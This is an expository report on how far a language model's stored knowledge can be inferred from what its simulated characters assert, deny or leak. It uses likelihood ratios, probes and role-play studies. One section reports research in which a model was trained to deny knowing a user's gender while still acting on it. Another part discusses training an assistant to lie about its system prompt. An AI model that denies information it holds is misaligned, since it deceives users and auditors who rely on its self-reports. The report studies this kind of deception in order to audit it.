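# Inferring what a language model knows from what its simulated characters assert or deny

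## The network, its characters and what "knowing" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Most people encounter one through a chatbot from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, as a polite assistant who answers questions in the first person. The same network can also write the lines of a physician, a wizard or Charles Darwin, and these characters disagree with one another. An accurately written Darwin does not know about DNA, although the network that writes his lines can also produce a detailed explanation of it. Anyone auditing a network for honesty, or deciding how far to trust its answers, therefore has to judge how strongly a character's statements count as evidence of what information the network has stored.

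The *network* is the trained model, meaning its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the computation it performs with them on a text. A *character* is the speaker whose words the network produces in a given context. The *assistant* is the helpful character that a developer trains the network to play by default.

### From predicted words to speakers

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the text "New Orleans is in" to show how a language model works. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" reflects the "New" before it, and a small neural network then reworks each list separately. The numbers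 the network computes along the way are its *activations*. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good network gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. To produce a longer text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the network again, a process called sampling. Since the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

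The weights get their values in two phases. In pre-training, an algorithm shows the network passages from an enormous collection of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Continuing text well requires information about the world and about the people who speak in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David and does not know that he is after the same job. A believable next line has to be consistent with Linda not knowing this, even though the story has just stated it.

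Developers make a chatbot by formatting the input as a script in which a user and an assistant take turns, and the network writes the assistant's lines. A base model can already do this passably if the input starts with some sample dialogue. The second phase, *post-training*, trains the network to play the assistant consistently. In its common form, the network generates several answers to the same request, people or another model rate them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. Developers can also put a *system prompt* before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to describe the role and the rules to follow.

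Changing the system prompt is enough to make a network contradict itself. If the prompt says that it is Aristotle, and a user asks whether the Earth moves, the network will probably answer that the Earth rests at the centre of the cosmos. If the prompt says that it is an astronomy teacher, it will probably answer that the Earth turns once a day and circles the Sun once a year. The weights are identical in both cases, and both answers draw on stored information, since a network with nothing stored about ancient cosmology could not write a convincing Aristotle.

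Researchers build their test material this way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) pairs the system prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther" with a question about whether the Earth is a globe. It also asks a lifelong citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation whether people have founded a permanent colony in another star system, and "yes" is the correct answer in that citizen's world.

Marks and colleagues argue that the assistant is also a character, one that post-training selects and refines, and that it is a very different kind of thing from the network that produces it. They therefore reject the view that the network speaks for itself through the assistant. Shanahan and colleagues go further and hold that there is no true voice behind the roles. This report relies only on the weaker claim that the assistant's statements are one character's testimony and need the same scrutiny as a simulated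 Aristotle's.

### Stating, reading and using

"The model knows that p" is a loose phrase even before any character enters. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, and nobody concludes that the dictionary knows anything. Whether a network has states that deserve the name of belief is a separate and harder question. The more modest notion here is *encoded knowledge*, information stored in the weights that some input can bring out. Even this covers three different findings:

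- The network can *state* p: some input makes it output p reliably.
- An observer can *read* p from the activations.
- The network *uses* p: the information shapes what it goes on to produce when p is not itself the question.

Researchers usually read p with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a set of activations as input and predicts one property, such as whether the sentence the network has just processed is true. The *truth direction* is the direction in activation space along which such a probe separates true statements from false ones. Researchers often score probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the detector ranks every pair in the wrong order.

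In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar topics, with answers that always suited a user of one particular gender. The training data never stated the gender outright, and further examples trained the model to deny having this information. When asked directly, the resulting assistant replies that it has "no information about your gender". The researchers then posed questions with two possible answers, where the right choice depended on the user's gender and the wording gave no clue to it. The original model scored about as well as chance, while the retrained model did far better, roughly matching the score the original model got when its prompt stated the gender. This artificial case shows that a network can use a fact its character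 claims not to have, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this.

A network can also fail to state a fact that a probe finds. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) collects many plausible answers to a question, pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one, and defines knowledge of the fact as K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, based on the probabilities that the network assigns to words, or internal, based on a linear probe on its activations.

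One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. When Gemma 2 9B had to produce an answer, it gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and K was 3 out of 8 pairs. The fuller answer "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong answer, for a K of 8 out of 8. Across three models, the probe's K exceeded that of the best outside measure by an average of 40%, with a range of 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

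I would be wrong to read this as proof that no input could have drawn the answer out.

Sampling one question a thousand times still tests only that question. When the researchers showed the network each candidate answer and asked whether it was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored 0.98, level with the wrong answer "BMW Group" and ahead of the rest. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. Still, the result shows that a network can give a wrong answer, even many times, while its activations contain the right information.

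The opposite failure, in which a network states a fact when asked but doesn't use it to answer other questions, is also common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains of two facts each. The models got nearly all the facts right when asked about them singly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that required both facts, in the first wording. A typical error was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies of network internals, which found that the network often retrieves the intermediate fact correctly in its activations but the later layers then fail to use it. Herrmann and Levinstein accordingly treat use as a separate requirement for belief. One test of use is to overwrite the relevant activations in the middle of the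 computation and see whether the output changes as it should.

### Weights and prompt

A network can get a fact from its weights or from its context, which is the text it is given. In ordinary use the weights are frozen, so a conversation doesn't change them. If a user mentions that her dog is called Biscuit, the assistant can repeat the name ten lines later, but a new conversation will start without it. Facts from a system prompt or a web search are also part of the context and don't change the weights. A character's correct statement is evidence about the weights only if nothing in the context supplied the answer.

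Whether a fact is in the weights or in the prompt also affects what a network can do with it. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", with written-out reasoning switched off. It kept only questions for which the model had correctly recalled each fact when asked about it separately. When the facts had to come from the weights, the models correctly answered 37–64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, mixed with 16 decoy chains and with invented names so that memory could not help, every model answered all the two-step questions correctly.

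Failure on a composed question is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the component facts. The result also depends on whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Once it has written that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*, that fact is in its context, and it needs to look up only one more.

### False statements and false denials

Shanahan and colleagues sort a chatbot's false statements into three kinds, by analogy with the reasons a person might say something false. Their paper is about base models, and they leave open how well their account applies after post-training.

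"Role play with large language models" distinguishes three ways a chatbot can say something false. It can make something up, which is called *confabulation*: the network produces a specific, fluent claim with no reliable encoded knowledge behind it. It can also say something false "in good faith", when the character is trying to tell the truth but the weights hold wrong information. For example, if a network's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, its helpful assistant names France, the 2018 winner, as the reigning champion, much as an informed person would have done before the final. The network can also play a character who deceives, such as a dishonest car dealer who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. According to the paper, repeated sampling and changes of context should make it possible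 to tell the three apart.

A character's false statement does not by itself show whether the network has the fact wrong. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may have the number wrong too, and the sentence on the page would be the same in both cases.

Aristotle's claim that the Earth is motionless fits none of the three kinds. The network did not make it up, since Aristotle taught it, the weights hold the correct astronomy, and Aristotle is not deceiving anyone. The claim belongs to a fourth kind, the *denial* of something the network has stored, in which a character says that a fact is false or claims not to know it. Other examples are Darwin's ignorance of DNA and the assistant's claim not to know the user's gender. Darwin's denial is accurate as a report about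 Darwin, so asking whether he is sincere does not reveal what the network has stored. Judging by its other answers, the trained assistant's denial is false even as a report about the assistant.

A *refusal*, by contrast, makes no claim about what the speaker knows. Marks and colleagues discuss an assistant told to keep its system prompt confidential. Replying "I don't know" would protect the prompt as well as "I can't say", but it would be untrue. They predict that training a network to give the untrue reply will push the assistant towards a character who is more willing to lie in general, and they recommend the open refusal instead.

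## When a statement is evidence about the network

The assistant that denied having information about its user's gender could still use that information to answer other questions. What a speaker says on one occasion is an imperfect guide to what the speaker knows, a problem linguists and psychologists faced long before language models existed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, and one who knows it but fails because of anxiety. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the underlying distinction in 1965 between *competence*, the knowledge behind an ability, and *performance*, what someone does with that knowledge on a particular occasion.

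Psychologists who study people watch for both kinds of error. According to the same paper, researchers who study language models almost always watch for only one. They hesitate to infer knowledge from a good answer but readily infer ignorance from a bad one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a case where the second inference fails. A base model may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet the probabilities it assigns to the alternative completions may show that it has the ability being tested.

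*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests assessing a network's competence from the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text, and treating its replies to prompts as performance. This helps when the prompt format is awkward, but not when the network is simulating a character, since a correct explanation of DNA is improbable in Darwin's lines even if the network has stored the relevant facts. To use a statement as evidence about the network, an auditor has to compare how probable it would be from this character if the network had stored the fact with how probable it would be if the network had not.

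### The likelihood ratio

Suppose someone asks a character about a fact and receives a statement in reply. The *likelihood ratio* compares two probabilities:

ratio = P(statement | fact stored, character, question) ÷ P(statement | fact not stored, character, question)

The standard statistical account is by Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*. They work with odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus itself, so that a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1. The rule for updating is then a single multiplication:

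odds after the statement = Bayes factor × odds before it

Here each hypothesis fixes the probability of the data, so the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 makes it more probable that the network has stored the fact, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged.

The table applies the rule to four statements. In each case the auditor starts with even odds that the network has stored the fact. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any real model.

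| Statement | Probability if stored | Probability if not stored | Ratio | Probability of storage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct day and month of an obscure botanist's birth | 0.8 | 1/365 | about 292 | above 0.99 |
| A correct answer to a yes/no question | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | about 0.64 |
| "I don't know" from an assistant that usually answers when it can | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 0.17 | about 0.14 |
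| "I have never heard of it" from a character living in 1882, asked about DNA | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |

Kass and Raftery also offer a rough verbal scale, on which a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 is strong, and anything higher is very strong. On this scale the birthday is very strong evidence and the yes/no answer is barely worth mentioning. The assistant's denial favours the absence of the fact by a factor of 6, so it is positive evidence but far from conclusive. The denial from 1882 is no evidence either way, because the role requires it whether or not the network has the fact.

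The starting odds matter too. If the botanist is so obscure that the auditor gives the network a 1% chance of having stored the birthday, the correct date raises this to about 75%, while a correct yes/no answer would raise it to just under 2%. So much text discusses DNA that the starting odds overwhelmingly favour storage, and the odds still do after the statement by the character from 1882.

### Correct details and lucky guesses

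The birthday is strong evidence because it is hard to guess. The *guessing baseline* is the probability that a character gives the correct answer without the stored fact, and it is the denominator of the ratio when the answer is correct. It is about one half for yes/no questions and is one quarter for questions with four equally plausible options.

The baseline can also be much higher than the number of possible answers suggests. There are thousands of languages, but anyone can guess that a novelist called Giovanni Rossi probably wrote in Italian. Gekhman and colleagues therefore restricted their questions to relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Where the baseline is uncertain, an experimenter can measure it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) does this with pairs of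 scenes that differ only in one hidden fact.

Specific correct content is strong evidence that the network has stored it, even when the character who says it is supposed to be ignorant. Suppose a character names a birthday in only 5% of conversations, whether or not the network has stored it, and otherwise says it doesn't know. When the character does name a date, it is right with probability 0.8 if the network has stored the birthday and 1/365 if not. The likelihood ratio for a correct date is (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 1/365), which is again 292. The character's reluctance makes correct answers rare but doesn't weaken them as evidence, because the 0.05 cancels out.

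A wrong date is much weaker evidence than a right one. If the character always names some date, it will name a wrong one with probability 0.2 when the network has stored the fact and 364/365 when it has not. The ratio is about one fifth, so the auditor's estimate falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. One correct date outweighs three wrong answers about the same date, even if the auditor generously assumes that the wrong answers are independent.

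Wrong answers can be evidence that the network has stored the right ones. A character told to lie might answer a yes/no question wrongly with probability 0.9 if the network has stored the fact, but only 0.5 if it has not, because the character would have to guess. A wrong answer is then 1.8 times as likely if the network has stored the fact. One such answer is weak evidence, but a guesser would get twenty separate questions all wrong only about once in a million attempts. Someone who sees only the score of zero might wrongly conclude that the network has stored none of the facts.

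### What a denial is worth

A character's denial is evidence that the network hasn't stored a fact only to the extent that the character would have stated the fact if the network had stored it. The assistant in the table would have done so nine times out of ten, so its failure to answer is some evidence. If a more cautious assistant says "I don't know" to half the questions it could answer and to 70% of those it could not, the ratio of the two rates is about 0.71, and the auditor's estimate of the probability that the network stores the fact falls only from 0.5 to 0.42. If a developer has trained an assistant to deny a politically sensitive fact, its denial is about as uninformative as one from the character from 1882.

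Real models can abstain on many questions that they would answer correctly if they had to choose. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose an option, it got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining, advised the model that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%.

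Some of the 63.7% must have been lucky guesses. If GPT-4o knew the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.637, so *k* is about 52%. This correction is crude because wrong options are rarely all equally tempting, but 52% is still far more than the 30% GPT-4o answered correctly when it could abstain. Although choosing a fifth option is not quite the same as claiming ignorance, the gap shows that an auditor can conclude little from an abstention when the instructions reward caution.

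Kumaran and colleagues explain abstention in two stages. The network first computes its confidence in an answer, then gives the answer if that confidence is above a threshold. They estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. The threshold varies a good deal between models. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions in the same test.

They also changed the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B directly. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. Abstentions fell from 66.5% at the least confident setting to 7.0% at the most confident, while accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 20% to about 50% of all questions. Roughly half of the additional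 answers were right, twice the rate expected from blind guessing, even though the model's weights had not changed.

An auditor can try to estimate the ratio's numerator and denominator for a particular character. For the numerator, the auditor asks the character about facts that other tests have shown the network has stored, and counts the denials. For the denominator, the auditor can do the same with questions about people who do not exist or events after the network's training ended. The estimates apply only to that character and similar questions, since changing the system prompt can alter both.

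### Confidence of tone

A character's confident tone is evidence that the network has learned a fact only if the character is more confident when the network has learned it than when it hasn't. If the character says "certainly" in 90% of its answers in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the word is not evidence either way.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models, now old, to play an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. Each character answered sets of ten science questions and separately estimated how many it could get right. The experts gave higher estimates than the laymen but were about as accurate. The role changed the character's confidence without changing the knowledge available to it.

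They also tested GPT-4o without a special role, on 100 questions from each of two collections. It got 74% right on the easier collection, with an average stated confidence of 77%, and 31% right on the harder one, with an average stated confidence of 87%. Someone judging by how confident it sounded would have trusted it more on the harder questions, where it was wrong more often.

Some instructions about character barely change the confidence a model states. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared the prompts "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT" and found little difference. But in the paper's ordinary tests, most stated confidence values were between 80% and 100%, so they are of little help in distinguishing what a network has stored from what it hasn't.

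Who supposedly gave an answer affects a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should total 100%. They totaled between roughly 135% and 243% when the user had supposedly given the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the assistant had.

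The network's probabilities can be more informative than the character's tone. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, the probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen option separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. The model's stated confidence separated them less well, though it helped predict when the model would abstain. Tone can therefore be informative, but an auditor has to check it against questions with known answers before giving it any weight.

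### Three traps

All of this assumes that the questioner knows the truth independently. Someone who doesn't know the botanist's birthday learns only that the assistant has named a day, and if it would have named that day whether or not the network knew the birthday, the ratio is 1. People may instead rely on how the answer sounds, which is not an independent check. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answer varied with its wording about uncertainty and with its length. Asking the same network to confirm the date can't replace checking a reference book, because the confirmation comes from the same weights and may repeat the same error. Even a questioner who has the correct answers must count the misses. Someone who asks for the birthdays of 365 obscure people can expect about one correct date by luck, and it will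 look impressive if it is the only one they report.

The answer may also come from the prompt rather than the weights. If the botanist's birthday is somewhere in the context, a network that has never stored it will give the right date about as often as one that has, and the ratio drops from 292 to about 1. If the user has only mentioned the botanist's star sign, about 30 days remain possible, and the ratio falls to about 24. Leading questions also lower the ratio, since "Was it the 14th of March?" turns a question with 365 possible answers into a yes/no question. The remedy is to ask in a fresh conversation, with search switched off and no hints in the question.

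The third trap is treating repeated samples from one character as independent evidence. Only if ten denials from the assistant in the table were independent, given what the network has stored, could an auditor raise the ratio of one sixth to the tenth power and get odds of about 60 million to one against storage. Suppose post-training has taught the assistant to deny the same one in ten stored facts in every conversation, and that it is equally consistent about facts the network lacks. Ten denials are then as probable as one, whether or not the network has stored the fact, so the ratio stays at one sixth however often the auditor asks.

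Models also repeat wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question many times. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their repeated errors were about as frequent or more frequent. For 9% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues asked, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but had not appeared once in 1,000 samples. An auditor needs another question about the fact, or another character with no reason to give the same reply, rather than more samples.

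## Characters that should know less than the network

To write the character from 1882 who has never heard of DNA, a network has to represent what DNA is, or at least enough to recognise that a question touches on it. It also has to represent that the character doesn't know about DNA, and keep its own knowledge of DNA out of everything the character says and does. None of this is necessary if the network has never stored any facts about DNA.

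A character *leaks* when it uses information it could not have. Psychologists call the human counterpart the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less. The more often characters leak what the network knows, the more strongly a character's silence about a fact suggests to an auditor that the network doesn't know it.

### A hidden fact and its twin

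Zhang tested the three steps separately, using 480 short scenes. In a typical scene, a character from a role-playing game stands nearby while somebody says where an object is, but the character either doesn't understand the language or can't hear the speech. A companion who missed the speech then asks about it. The network's input contains the full text of the speech, a description of the character, and a structured record of the scene, which lists the languages the character knows or marks the speech as inaudible.

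A character might name the right hiding place by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In one scene, Alex says that a glove is in the church, and the record marks this as inaudible to a character called Mira Sen. In the twin, Alex says that a broom is in the stairwell. *Net use* compares how often replies name the fact from their own version with how often they name the fact from the twin:

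net use = P(reply names its own version's object or place) − P(reply names the twin's object or place)

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, had Mira report the glove in the church in the first version and the broom in the stairwell in the second. Each reply named the fact from its own version and not the fact from the other, so net use for this pair is 100 percentage points. Net use would have been zero if Mira had guessed "the church" both times, because the guess would have counted as a hit in the first version and a miss in the second. It would also have been zero if she had said both times that she heard nothing.

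Zhang ran the main scenes on 11 models with publicly downloadable weights, each with at most 40 billion weights. Average net use was 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 points for speech it couldn't hear, and no model was below 45 in either condition. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place, so the characters were getting it from the speech. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and still 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it.

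A network could leak because it misreads the scene, so Zhang also asked the models, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For the language scenes, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time. In scenes where the model answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than across all scenes. The models could also translate the hidden words, but they failed to keep the character from using the translation. Sometimes the contradiction appeared within a single reply, as when a character says, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and then adds that it was something about the parking lot.

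Misreading explains some of the leaks. In all 288 scenes, GLM-4.7-Flash answered that the character understood the foreign speech, and two other models often got the hearing question wrong.

A second group of scenes added actions that the character couldn't see and private messages that it couldn't read. In 96 of these scenes, which used invented characters, net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language. Four of the models also chose which of two places the character would search. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other made them choose the new place 49 to 63 points more often. A character can therefore reveal a fact without mentioning it, much as the assistant that denied knowing its user's gender did when it answered other questions.

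In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap when models answer questions about a character instead of playing one. Each of their 1,147 stories is two sentences long. In one, the crisps in a can are mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-5 correctly judged whether the character knew the hidden fact in 98.5% of the stories. It correctly predicted what the character would do next, such as paying for the crisps or reporting the mould, in only 64.4%. It correctly judged whether the character's action was reasonable in 40.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

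This failure occurs partly because the model fails to use what it can infer about a character's knowledge when predicting what the character will do. When Gu and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answer about what the character knew back into the prompt, the model's accuracy at predicting the character's next action rose from 67.0% to 96.9%.

### Models that keep the fact in

Most of the proprietary models that Zhang tested did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 point in each of the four main conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 35.8 points when the record stated outright that the character hadn't understood, and 26.0 when it listed the character's languages. More reasoning before the reply reduced the latter figure to 3.0.

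All six models translated both hidden words in at least 92% of tests, and when the character could understand the speech, it passed the content on about 99% of the time, so their low net use doesn't come from misunderstanding the speech or refusing to repeat anything. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked at 71.2 and 78.3 points.

A character that leaks little under one prompt format may leak much more under another, so an auditor can't assume that a leak rate measured with one prompt will hold for the next. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had a net use of 0 for unheard speech in the second group of scenes. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene record to match the first group, its net use rose to 62 points, and in a repetition with new scenes it rose from 0 to 96. In that repetition, the layout had little effect on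 Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the description of the character raised its net use from 6 to 72 points. With all the changes combined, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

Instructions and reasoning did not reliably fix the problem in the open-weight models. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, from above 80. Letting the models reason in writing first made almost no difference for foreign speech. Asking a model to list what the character could perceive, and then to answer from that list, cut net use by 64.7% on average, but some models included the hidden fact in the list.

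The remedy that worked was removing the hidden fact from the input. Zhang replaced each inaccessible event with its visible part, such as Alex appearing to put something away, based on the scene's record of who can perceive what. Averaged over four kinds of hidden event, this lowered net use from 60.7 points to zero, and the hidden fact no longer affected where characters searched. Deleting the event entirely also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned the visible part, which they were entitled to know, in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the event was replaced.

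These are short scenes built from templates, each with one hidden fact. The proprietary models were asked only what the others had said. The scoring looks sound, since two annotators agreed with it on whether a reply used the fact in 773 of 782 cases.

### From the prompt to the weights

In all of Zhang's scenes, the hidden fact is in the prompt. A reply that mentions the glove in the church shows that the network used the prompt, and shows nothing about what is stored in its weights. The general finding, that a network can state what a character doesn't know and still write lines that depend on it, should carry over to facts stored in the weights. The percentages shouldn't, because a sentence in a short prompt is conspicuous and in most texts the details a writer includes matter, whereas the network has to retrieve a stored fact in response to a question before it can use it.

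Two parts of the method don't carry over either. A researcher can't easily make a twin of a network that differs in one stored fact, so the guessing baseline has to be estimated another way. And editing the prompt can't remove a fact from the weights.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, found this second problem with characters from four series of novels. They placed each character at a point in the story and asked about events before and after it. For instance, Harry Potter in his fifth year at school shouldn't mention his later marriage to Ginny Weasley. Even when the prompt told it not to mention anything from the character's future, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, answered only 46.0% of the questions about future events consistently, according to another language model that graded the replies.

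The researchers then supplied only book passages from before the character's point in the story. This is close to Zhang's filter, but it raised the score only to 51.0%, because the network had already stored much of the rest of the plot. Another method raised it to 94.5%. A separate run of the model first identified the book and chapter the question referred to. If the event came after the character's point in the story, the researchers added a hint to the prompt that the question concerned the character's future. The model already had the information to place the events in order, but usually didn't use it while playing the character. The same difficulty arises when a user tells an assistant to ignore everything after a certain date.

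More recently, *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. In one example, a model playing William Shakespeare is asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and should say no. In a separate conversation, the model plays Shakespeare again and answers a multiple-choice question about who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. The five options include the true answer, a custodian at her orphanage, and "I cannot answer that question". Han and colleagues call it a compliance gap when the character denies knowing the person but then picks any option other than the abstention.

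For people and characters from outside the role's world, GPT-5.5 had a gap of 87.8%. Its characters denied knowing the person in 643 of 732 cases, and the published figures imply that they never abstained after doing so. They picked the true answer in 519 of the 643. To check whether these were lucky guesses, the researchers asked the model about the same facts while it played the person concerned, such as Beth Harmon, and it got 510 of the 519 right. With no role, it got 95.6% right. The 519 true answers are leaks from the weights, since nothing in the prompt indicated which option was true.

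A large gap does not always indicate a leak. GPT-4o's gap was also large, at 78.0%, or 571 cases, but it picked the true answer in only 60 of them, less than half the number expected from random choice among the four other options. The prompt asked for the answer the character would most likely give, and a wrong guess about Beth Harmon is a plausible answer for Shakespeare. Han and colleagues checked stored knowledge only where the character had been right, so a wrong answer could mean either that the network lacked the fact or that it had stored the fact but selected another answer. The 519 true answers from GPT-5.5 are far more informative about what a network has stored than either gap percentage.

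GPT-5.5's gap was 4.5% when the questions concerned modern concepts such as smartphones. Gemini 3.5 Flash's gap was also much smaller for these questions, at 6.8% compared with 55.6%. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and characters are harder to suppress than general concepts. The form of the questions may matter as well. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?", put to Shakespeare, is about his own habits, and the anachronism is hard to miss. The question about Beth Harmon reads like a quiz question and includes the answer among its options.

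The order of questions had a large effect. In the main test, GPT-4o's characters abstained on 10.4% of the questions about people from outside their world. When the model was first asked, in the same conversation, whether the character knew the person, it abstained on 80.6%. The earlier "no" may have made the character's limits more prominent in the context, or the model may merely have kept its answers consistent. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

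### Does training for correct answers erode "I don't know"?

One explanation for leaks is that post-training rewards them. Suppose a character in a training example is asked something it has no way of knowing. The realistic reply is "I don't know", but raters or automatic checks score the correct answer higher. After many such examples, the network will tend to give any answer it has, whichever character is speaking.

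In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had GPT models simulate hundreds of ordinary people, identified only by title and surname, answering general-knowledge questions with numbers. Real people's estimates vary widely, but in one of the later models, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium, 660 °C. The researchers called this *hyper-accuracy distortion*. Earlier models didn't show it, so the researchers suggested that training for truthfulness might be the cause.

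They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which five-year-old Alice estimates how long a journey to the Moon would take. Alice has heard that the Moon is 238,900 miles away. She divides by the speed of the family car and correctly gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

The Alice example is only an anecdote, and other results from models of the same generation conflict with it. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,296 children aged one to six. Each child had to work out another person's false belief about where an object was or what a box contained. Both models gave more correct answers, in more complex language, as the simulated age increased. So post-training hadn't removed their ability to play someone less capable, at least when the task focused on age. Newer models may also have been more accurate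 in the study by Aher and colleagues simply because they had stored more facts.

Ahn and colleagues used a grading model to check each reply for consistency and to rate how well it fitted the character's personality, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the hints made GPT-4o's characters admit ignorance more often, its average personality rating fell from 6.26 to 6.02. The researchers thought the grader gave higher ratings to replies that disclosed information. The difference is small, but a developer who trained a model on ratings like these would be rewarding it for disclosing what its characters shouldn't know.

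Training for correct answers doesn't inevitably destroy realistic ignorance. The six proprietary models Zhang tested are trained intensively to answer correctly, yet five of them rarely leaked. Rewarding correctness alone may still produce leaks that other training, such as on role-play or on admitting uncertainty, can prevent. Zhang's results can't confirm this, because the study didn't compare any model before and after post-training, and some of the proprietary models also reasoned briefly before they replied. GPT-5.5 gave 519 true answers in a different test, so a heavily trained model can still leak stored facts. That result doesn't show that facts in the weights are harder to suppress than facts in the prompt, because Zhang tested a different model, GPT-6 Sol, and used open conversation instead of printed options.

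Zhang offers another explanation, based on pre-training. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things that the characters fail to notice, so a network that has learned from novels has had a lot of practice at continuing scenes using information the characters lack. When Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, net use was 76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play. These similar rates fit the idea that role-playing models write as authors do, but they don't prove a common cause. Both explanations could be true, and running the same scenes on a base model and its post-trained version would help to separate them.

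### What a leak proves and what silence leaves open

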